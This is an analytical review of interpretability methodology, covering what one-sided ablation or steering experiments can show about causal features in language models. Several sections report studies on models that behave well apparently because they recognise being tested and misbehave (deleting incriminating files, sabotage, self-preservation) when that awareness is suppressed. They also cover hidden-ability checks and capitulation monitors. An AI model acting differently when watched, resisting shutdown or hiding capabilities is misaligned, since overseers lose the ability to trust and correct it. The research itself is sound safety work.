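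A researcher can look for where the computation happens by repeating the swap at successively earlier layers. If swapping the direction works at layer 15 but no comparable swap works at layer 12, components between those layers probably assemble the signal. The researcher can then fix individual attention heads and MLPs there at their values from the other prompt, and see which substitutions stop the signal from forming. This procedure can still miss a signal that earlier layers represent differently, for example across several directions.

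Whether this gap matters depends on the claim. If a direction only passes a signal along, the model still relies on it to decline questions, but the direction may not be where the model identifies an entity as unknown. Che and Li's definition of use covers only the claim about reliance.

### Whether the effect belongs to the named variable

Researchers also have to show that a feature represents the variable in its label. An edit may change a behavior because of something else that it alters at the same time. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, proposed subtracting the effect of a matched edit that lacks the identity of the variable:

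specificity = effect of the edit − effect of the matched edit

Eftekharizadeh applied this to models' explanations of their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when asked to explain their answers. They might still have used the cue internally while writing the explanations.

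One test copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that explained it, which shifted the measure of the explanation by 0.194. Copying activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong option shifted it by 0.189. Almost any activations from the earlier run would apparently have had this effect, whatever the expert had said, so the first shift alone does not show that the cue matters.

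Another test removed a direction that represented which option the cue had named. In Llama 3.2 3B, this direction accounted for about 95% of the variation that the cue produced in the activations of new examples. Removing it had more effect than removing a random direction with a realistic spread. However, removing a direction computed the same way from scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of the effect. Under Eftekharizadeh's rule, a control must reproduce less than half of the effect, so the direction failed.

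This control may be too strict, because the scrambled direction, like Raj's shuffled ones, probably retains part of the real one. Randomizing the sign doesn't cancel that part out here, because projecting out v and projecting out −v are the same edit. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that scrambling changes more than the cue's identity and calls the comparison a stress test. The real direction's effect was also only 0.28% of the effect of changing the cue itself. These results are a good reason to doubt that this direction accounts for the explanations, but they provide little evidence about features with large effects.

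A fourth model, Llama 3.2 1B, met the criterion in a test that swapped values along the direction. Eftekharizadeh then measured how far each edit moved the activations. The real edit moved them about three times as far as the edit from scrambled labels and about twelve times as far as the random one. The size of such an edit depends on how much the activations vary along the vector, not on the vector's length. The real edit might therefore have had a larger effect only because it was larger. The experiment also changed two things at once, because the new cue named a different option and so no longer agreed with the model's answer.

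Similarly, a direction labeled "unknown" might partly represent unusual spelling, since unknown entities tend to have unusual names. To test this, an experimenter could set the direction to values recorded from known entities with equally unusual names. If the model declined to answer just as often as it did with values from unknown entities, the label would be wrong, even if the interventions had succeeded in both directions.

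### Validation and identification

Lin and Liu summarize the general problem as "Validation is not identification." A validation metric, such as the size of a patching effect, measures what changed when the researcher intervened. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that change points to one mechanism and rules out the others. In activation patching, the researcher assumes that the edit opens no dormant pathway. Steering with a sparse autoencoder latent requires two assumptions: that the autoencoder's dictionary matches the variables the model uses, and that each latent is a single variable. Lin and Liu cite evidence against these two assumptions from Leask and colleagues, who found that about a third of the latents in a large autoencoder had no counterpart in a smaller one trained on the same data.

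Lin and Liu audited ten papers, all classified by one person. They judged that five treated a validation metric as support for a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions the claim needed. Three discussed the metric with caveats but didn't fully separate the two. The remaining two did separate them, and both were mainly critiques of existing methods.

Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers. The coders found the same substitution in 19 papers under a strict rule for settling disagreements and in 26 under a lenient one. They found no section on identification assumptions in any of the 30, but that figure is nearly worthless because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where such a section wouldn't appear. They agreed only modestly on whether a paper had disclosed its assumptions (κ = 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The case that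 the problem is common therefore depends mainly on the ten papers that Lin and Liu chose by hand. Their logical point holds without the counts, because the three-unit network alone shows that researchers can get perfect scores in both directions and still identify the wrong pathway.

The main reply is that much interpretability research is engineering. If the aim is to make a model refuse more often, a vector that does so without side effects succeeds, whatever pathway it works through. Lin and Liu accept this for papers that avoid causal language, but that concession is too narrow. "Adding this vector makes the model refuse more often" is a causal claim, and a controlled experiment establishes it directly for the tested prompts. The further assumptions are needed only for claims about how the model behaves without the vector.

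Joshi and colleagues answer that control without identification is fragile. A steering vector that works on one set of prompts can fail on another, and someone who doesn't know why it works can't predict when it will stop. This is a fair warning about safety-critical uses, where nobody can test every input in advance. For most other purposes, an engineer can measure the vector's effect on new prompts without knowing what it represents. An engineer who wants Gemma to decline more questions about obscure films, for example, can rely on the 46-point steering effect as long as it holds up on such questions. To explain why the unedited model declined one of those questions, however, the engineer would have to rely on the 1.5-point effect.

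## What a result in one direction can support

A researcher who has only removed a feature, or only amplified it, can still draw a useful conclusion. A single ablation is rarely enough to show that a feature causes a behavior, but it can refute a claim that the ablation would have the opposite effect.

### Suppression alone

Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, studied how chat models give up correct answers when a user objects. They asked eight Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters 568 trivia questions, and answered each reply with an objection such as "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" They used four kinds of objection (plain doubt, an appeal to an expert, disappointment, and an appeal to what other people think), with five wordings of each. They counted a flip when a model that had been right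 committed to a wrong answer, and a hold when it kept the right one.

For each question that produced both outcomes, they subtracted the average activation before a hold from the average before a flip, and they averaged these differences over questions. They required each direction to meet two conditions, fixed before they collected any data, before they used it. The direction had to separate flips from holds with an AUC of at least 0.70 on questions left out of the calculation, and that AUC had to exceed the average from 20 shufflings of the labels by two standard deviations. To check the procedure, they looked for a direction that separates conversations with an objection from those without one, and its AUC was 1.000 in every model. The capitulation direction met both conditions in all three models with at least 7 billion parameters and in none of the smaller models.

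Aamir and Bin Adil then projected the direction out at every layer in two of the models that had passed. They did the same in Qwen2.5 1.5B, whose direction had failed, as a negative control.

| Model | AUC | Gate | Flips with no edit | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.632 | Failed | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to 2.1) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.710 | Passed | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to 4.8) |
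| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.778 | Passed | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen 7B, the ablation prevented about a quarter of the flips. The share of replies that gave no definite answer barely changed, so the model was keeping its answers more often and not just avoiding one.

The negative control was meant to show that ablation doesn't cause a general disturbance in models, but it is too imprecise to show this. Its interval includes a drop of 4.8 points, which is the whole effect in Qwen 7B, and the two estimates differ by about one standard error. The control also comes from a different model, so it can't show how a general disturbance would affect Qwen 7B. Removing a direction computed from shuffled labels in Qwen 7B would have been a closer comparison.

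Aamir and Bin Adil also conclude that the further a direction scores above the gate, the more its removal matters. Three models are little evidence for a trend, and the estimates don't follow one. Llama's direction scored higher than Qwen 1.5B's, but removing it moved flips the wrong way. A planned ablation on Qwen 14B, which passed the gate at 0.720, would have added a fourth estimate, but they postponed it because of a spending limit they had set in advance.

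The direction may also partly encode the objection's wording. Each kind of objection appeared only once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection. In Qwen 7B, 57.1% of the attention heads in the first layer, which is too early to register a decision, separated flips from holds better than their shuffled-label thresholds. To check this, Aamir and Bin Adil computed a separate direction for each kind of objection. All 46 cosine similarities between these directions were positive, which suggests that they share something besides wording, but in Qwen 7B the lowest was only 0.10.

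The study is unusually open about technical choices that can change a result of this size, and it documents five:

- Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic changed the label of roughly one conversation in ten, so Aamir and Bin Adil ran everything in 32-bit.
- Counting evasive replies together with flips reversed the apparent order of two kinds of objection in Qwen 1.5B.
- Some wordings left out a request to reconsider, and models then answered the framing instead of the question. Told that its friends disagreed, a model might reply that it has no friends. Between 50% and 99% of apparent withdrawals were of this kind.
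- The software for editing activations sent Llama 8B into repetitive loops in 13% of replies, with or without the ablation, compared with under 1% in ordinary use.
- A threshold that assumed a bell curve rejected Qwen 7B's best attention head, which had an AUC of 0.840, although the head passed a stricter test that made no such assumption.

The loops matter most for the ablations. They were equally common in both conditions, so they don't bias the comparison, but the Llama result comes from a model that was not behaving normally.

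Aamir and Bin Adil did not try to induce capitulation by adding the direction, though they call this a natural next step and note that a failure would be informative. Their evidence therefore supports the claim that projecting this direction out of Qwen2.5 7B makes it abandon correct trivia answers about a quarter less often. They describe the direction as "causally implicated" in that model's capitulation, which is reasonable if the edit did no general damage.

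Even then, the direction might be permissive, meaning that capitulation requires it but it doesn't make the model give in. For example, it could represent that the user has objected. Qwen 7B normally corrects 19.4% of its wrong answers after an objection, and removing such a direction should also lower that rate. A more direct test would be to add the direction in conversations where the model normally keeps its answer and measure whether it gives in.

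### What a null result rules out

The ablations in Llama 8B and Qwen 1.5B both count as null results, but they support different conclusions. Llama's interval rules out a drop of more than 2.0 points, or about 9% of its flips, which is evidence that removing this vector does little. Qwen 1.5B's interval allows a drop of 5.9 points from a baseline of 24.0%, or about a quarter, so the effect could be as large, relative to the baseline, as the one in Qwen 7B.

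A researcher should therefore report a null result as an upper limit on the effect of a particular edit. Concluding that the model doesn't use the feature requires ruling out backup mechanisms and incomplete removal. The Llama direction also passed the gate by only 0.01, so a better estimate of it might have had more effect. The result is evidence against that vector, but much weaker evidence that Llama has no direction for capitulation.

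### Suppression by raising a different feature

An experimenter can also suppress a behavior by adding something. Training a model on bad advice makes some latents more active, such as the "toxic persona" latent. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) covers the latents that become less active. The latent whose activity fell the most, which OpenAI calls the "assistant persona" latent, responds strongly to the marker that opens each of the assistant's replies and to explanatory web pages written in a tone similar to ChatGPT's.

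Adding this latent's direction at every token, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation, reduced misalignment to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Incoherent replies also stayed below 1%, whereas the other latents that reduced misalignment made replies less coherent.

Restoring good behavior by raising assistant-persona latents doesn't show that the models became misaligned because they had lost the assistant persona, just as aspirin relieving a headache doesn't show that a lack of aspirin caused it. OpenAI tested for that cause by lowering such latents in the original model to see whether misalignment appeared. Many of the latents that best restored good behavior had only a limited ability to cause misalignment. OpenAI therefore distinguishes "protective" features from "active drivers" such as the toxic persona, which work in both directions. A protective feature resembles the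 sprinkler in Mackie's house fire, whose absence lets a fire spread but doesn't start one.

Calling the latent "protective" may still overstate the result. A large enough push toward the assistant persona might override any unusual persona, whatever produced it. A closer test would restore the latent in a misaligned model to the value it has in the original model on the same prompt. If that removed the misalignment, the drop in the latent would have been part of the cause.

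The existing result establishes that strongly raising one latent makes these models behave well again on the tested prompts. A developer who wanted to use this as a remedy would also want to know its side effects. According to an automated comparison, raising the latent produced "clear, neutral, practical advice" and lowering it produced whimsical, abstract answers, so a model with the latent permanently raised might write dull stories.

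### Induction alone

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports an induction result for a direction that separates test-like prompts from ordinary ones. Adding this direction to Olmo 3 and Qwen 3 models raised the average score a judge gave their replies for showing awareness of being tested. The increase varied by model, and very strong steering degraded performance. The layers where steering worked best were scattered through the network before fine-tuning, but the effect was limited to a few layers after supervised fine-tuning.

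Taken alone, such an increase shows that adding the vector can make these models talk about being tested. It doesn't show that the vector causes them to do so unprompted, because adding a representation of tests may just make a model more likely to mention tests.

Induction can be enough to show that a model is able to do something, without a suppression test. If an edit that carries no information about the answers makes a model solve problems it had been failing, the model already had the ability in some form, because damage hardly ever produces correct answers.

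### An effect opposite to the prediction

A single test can also refute a causal claim. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) followed Pythia models as they learned to complete sentences such as the one about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. Early in training, the models wrongly preferred the name that appears twice. The 160-million-parameter model's accuracy fell as low as 31.7%, compared with 50% for guessing.

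One possible cause of the wrong preference was a "duplication" direction, present at the repeated name's second appearance, that encodes whether the name has occurred before. Dahiya and Blondin found that a linear decoder could read this information from the activations. If the direction was the cause, subtracting it should have improved accuracy.

| Multiple of the direction subtracted | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
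|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.317 | 0.297 | 0.290 | 0.270 | 0.230 |
| Logit difference (correct − repeated name) | −0.753 | −0.807 | −0.859 | −0.954 | −1.072 |

Accuracy fell at every step. When Dahiya and Blondin made the same edit with a decoder trained on shuffled labels, a random direction at right angles to the real one, or five other random directions, accuracy stayed about the same.

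This result is stronger evidence against the claim than a null result would have been, because backups usually shrink an effect and seldom reverse it. The main remaining defense is that removing the direction helped but the edit did more damage. The controls count against that, since they barely changed accuracy. Subtracting four times the direction may push the activation far past the point where the direction is absent, but smaller edits had already lowered accuracy. Dahiya and Blondin also fitted the direction on the same 300 prompts they used for the test, so unfamiliar prompts can't explain the failure.

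The refutation covers one direction in one small model at one stage of training. Other information at the same position did lower the logit difference. Replacing the whole activation there with one from a sentence without the repetition raised the logit difference from −0.753 to 0.200, and replacing it with a random vector of equal length raised it to 0.167. Dahiya and Blondin traced part of the wrong preference to 21 attention heads that copy the repeated name. Replacing those heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name raised the logit difference by 0.804.

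The test also does not establish the reverse claim, that the duplication direction makes the model choose the right name. For that claim, the result is a one-sided ablation, so the experimenter would still need to amplify the direction and see whether accuracy improves.

### Safety tests that inhibit awareness of testing

AI developers use one-sided interventions to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognizes a test. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025), the safety report released with that model, describes 100 invented scenarios that offer a chance to misbehave, such as deleting incriminating files before an audit. The model misbehaved in none of them, but in more than 80% it wrote that it was being tested.

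Anthropic then chose 14 vectors that seemed related to recognizing a test and subtracted each one at every token. Ten were autoencoder latents with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one saying the assistant is being tested and one saying it is talking with a user. Subtracting any of the 14 reduced remarks about testing. For some vectors, it also led to misbehavior, in 8–9% of scenarios at most and usually in 5% or fewer. Ten random latents of the same length caused no misbehavior. Without any edit, the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, misbehaved in about 11% of the scenarios.

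The effect of the edits varied between tests. They produced one or a few cases of misbehavior in 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, and none in a test about financial crimes. An earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to the same edits.

These results show that pushing Sonnet 4.5 away from certain vectors makes it misbehave in some scenarios where it otherwise would not. Anthropic goes further, concluding that the model's good behavior depends partly on awareness of being evaluated. It also lists other explanations. The edit may have impaired the model's reasoning or made it take every available action without considering the ethics. The vectors may also mix awareness of testing with a disposition to behave well. The random control vectors make general damage less likely, but Anthropic matched their length only to the autoencoder latents, not to the four vectors from prompt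 pairs.

The opposite test would add the same vectors in cases where a model misbehaves, as the earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did. If misbehavior fell, impaired reasoning would be a much less plausible explanation for why it rose when the vectors were subtracted. But a vector that mixes awareness with ethics would also produce both results. Anthropic did increase remarks about testing by another method, which exaggerates the difference between the logits of Sonnet 4.5 and its predecessor, but that method doesn't act on these vectors.

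Some evidence also comes from 1,000 unedited runs of the earlier version. Among the runs without remarks about testing, four of the latents predicted misbehavior slightly better than chance. This fits the idea that ordinary variation in these latents matters, but Anthropic stresses that the prediction was weak.

Anthropic repeated the experiment on Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and included a similar test in its April report on Claude Mythos Preview. In Opus 4.6, subtracting the vector for testing versus conversation moderately increased misaligned behavior in automated audits, mainly cooperation with users or instructions that asked for something harmful. Misbehavior stayed near zero in tests of sabotage, blackmail, framing someone for a crime, deception and sycophancy.

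The blackmail result is less reassuring because the edit didn't fully remove the model's awareness of being tested. Anthropic checked for this awareness by applying an activation oracle, a tool that describes a model's activations in words, to 50 tokens from each transcript. Subtracting the vector nearly eliminated open remarks about testing and substantially reduced the unspoken signs of awareness, but those signs remained fairly common. The null result therefore shows that Opus 4.6 doesn't start blackmailing people when it stops mentioning tests, but how it would act with no suspicion at all is still uncertain.

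The oracle may also overstate the awareness that remained, because one suspicious description among the 50 was enough to count. If it gave a false alarm on 2% of tokens, independently, it would flag

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

of transcripts from a model with no awareness whatever. Running it on ordinary conversations would show how often this happens.

Anthropic also inhibited vectors for awareness and for refusal in Opus 4.6 during two laboratory tasks, to check whether the model was hiding knowledge of biology. Scores didn't change significantly. A clear improvement would have been strong evidence of hidden ability, but the lack of one is weaker evidence against it, since some awareness may have remained here too.

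*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to the bidirectional standard, using one intervention to suppress awareness of testing and an inverse one to elicit it. Suppressing awareness didn't increase self-preservation in either of two models, as it would be expected to if they had been hiding the tendency. The paper also shows why correlations can't establish whether a model is hiding it. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed awareness in 42.6% of cases and self-preservation in only 12.7%, which could mean either that it has good values or that it was pretending to have them because it recognized the test.

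### When control is all that matters

Some researchers doubt that interpretability needs causal explanations of this kind. Joshi and colleagues, who disagree, describe the pragmatic position Nanda and colleagues took in 2025, that researchers should choose proxy tasks on which success would mean progress toward an ultimate goal, and judge their methods by behavior on those tasks. On this view, internal measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, would not count as progress.

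The case for testing only one direction is strongest when someone wants to prevent a behavior. A developer who wants to repair a misaligned model can raise the assistant persona latent without knowing whether lowering it would cause misalignment. The developer needs to know how far misalignment falls, on how many kinds of prompt, and what else changes. An induction test doesn't measure any of these, and the developer could spend the same effort testing the remedy on new prompts. An intervention that works in both directions on one set of prompts may still fail on another.

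Monitoring needs even less evidence, because an alarm based on the capitulation direction only has to detect when a model is about to give in. The direction has an AUC of 0.778 on held-out questions, so it ranks a random flip above a random hold about 78% of the time. That is too low for a dependable alarm, regardless of what an ablation would show.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would also succeed there but fail at the real goal. They cite findings that steering vectors are unreliable on new prompts, that edited facts revert when someone paraphrases the question, and that probes built on autoencoder latents fail when the data change.

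These failures show that control often doesn't transfer, but not that features with better causal support transfer more reliably. To test whether they do, researchers could measure how well features that pass in only one direction control behavior on new prompts, compared with features that pass in both.

The reply is more convincing as advice about what to test. A developer who measured only how often a model abandons correct answers wouldn't notice if removing the capitulation direction also made the model ignore valid corrections. Considering the rival explanation suggests testing for that.

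The pragmatic approach also requires test inputs that resemble those the model will get in use. Developers can collect such inputs for many products, but they may not be able to in research on evaluation awareness, because a model may recognize any test as a test. A developer who relies on the results of inhibiting that awareness therefore needs some reason to think that the edited model resembles one that doesn't suspect it is being tested, and the change in behavior can't provide that reason.

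### Schemes for grading claims

Several recent proposals would tie the wording of a claim to the evidence behind it. They would treat the capitulation result quite differently.

Joshi and colleagues' version of Pearl's causal ladder would limit the claim about Qwen 7B to the edit's effect under the tested conditions, much as the wording above does. But average results for induction and suppression both belong on the ladder's middle level, so readers can't tell from a claim's level which of the two the researcher tested.

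Lin and Liu propose a disclosure norm instead of a set of grades. A paper would state whether its claim is causal, name its strategy for identifying the cause, list its assumptions, stress-test at least one of them, and explain how the conclusion would change if they failed. The capitulation study, for example, assumes that ablation does no general damage to Qwen 7B. If ablation did cause such damage, the study could claim only that "this edit reduces capitulation", not that "the model's capitulation depends on this direction". The norm makes this gap visible, provided the researchers think of the right assumption.

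Bugaud's *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks* sets out three stages called Predict, Intervene and Validate. The researcher first registers a prediction and tests it blind on models not used to form it, then intervenes at several strengths with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds on unfamiliar data. Aamir and Bin Adil registered their hypotheses in advance and used a control, but tried only one strength of ablation and one kind of question. These stages improve a test in either direction, so a researcher who studied only suppression could complete all three.

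*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) offers a checklist for claims to have found a minimal circuit. In a demonstration, an auditing tool applied the checklist to a toy explanation of the circuit that completes the sentence about John and Mary. The explanation met most of the criteria but failed two, which require repeating the search from several random starting points and exploring ties when deciding which parts to prune. If either step is skipped, the circuit may be one of several that work equally well.

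Che and Li's four claims are the most useful of these schemes for one-directional results, because they include separate tests for sufficiency and for use. Under that scheme, Aamir and Bin Adil have evidence of association in all three larger models and of control in Qwen 7B. Their evidence of use in Qwen 7B is partial, because they projected the direction out instead of setting it to its value from a matched conversation in which the model holds firm. They did not test sufficiency.
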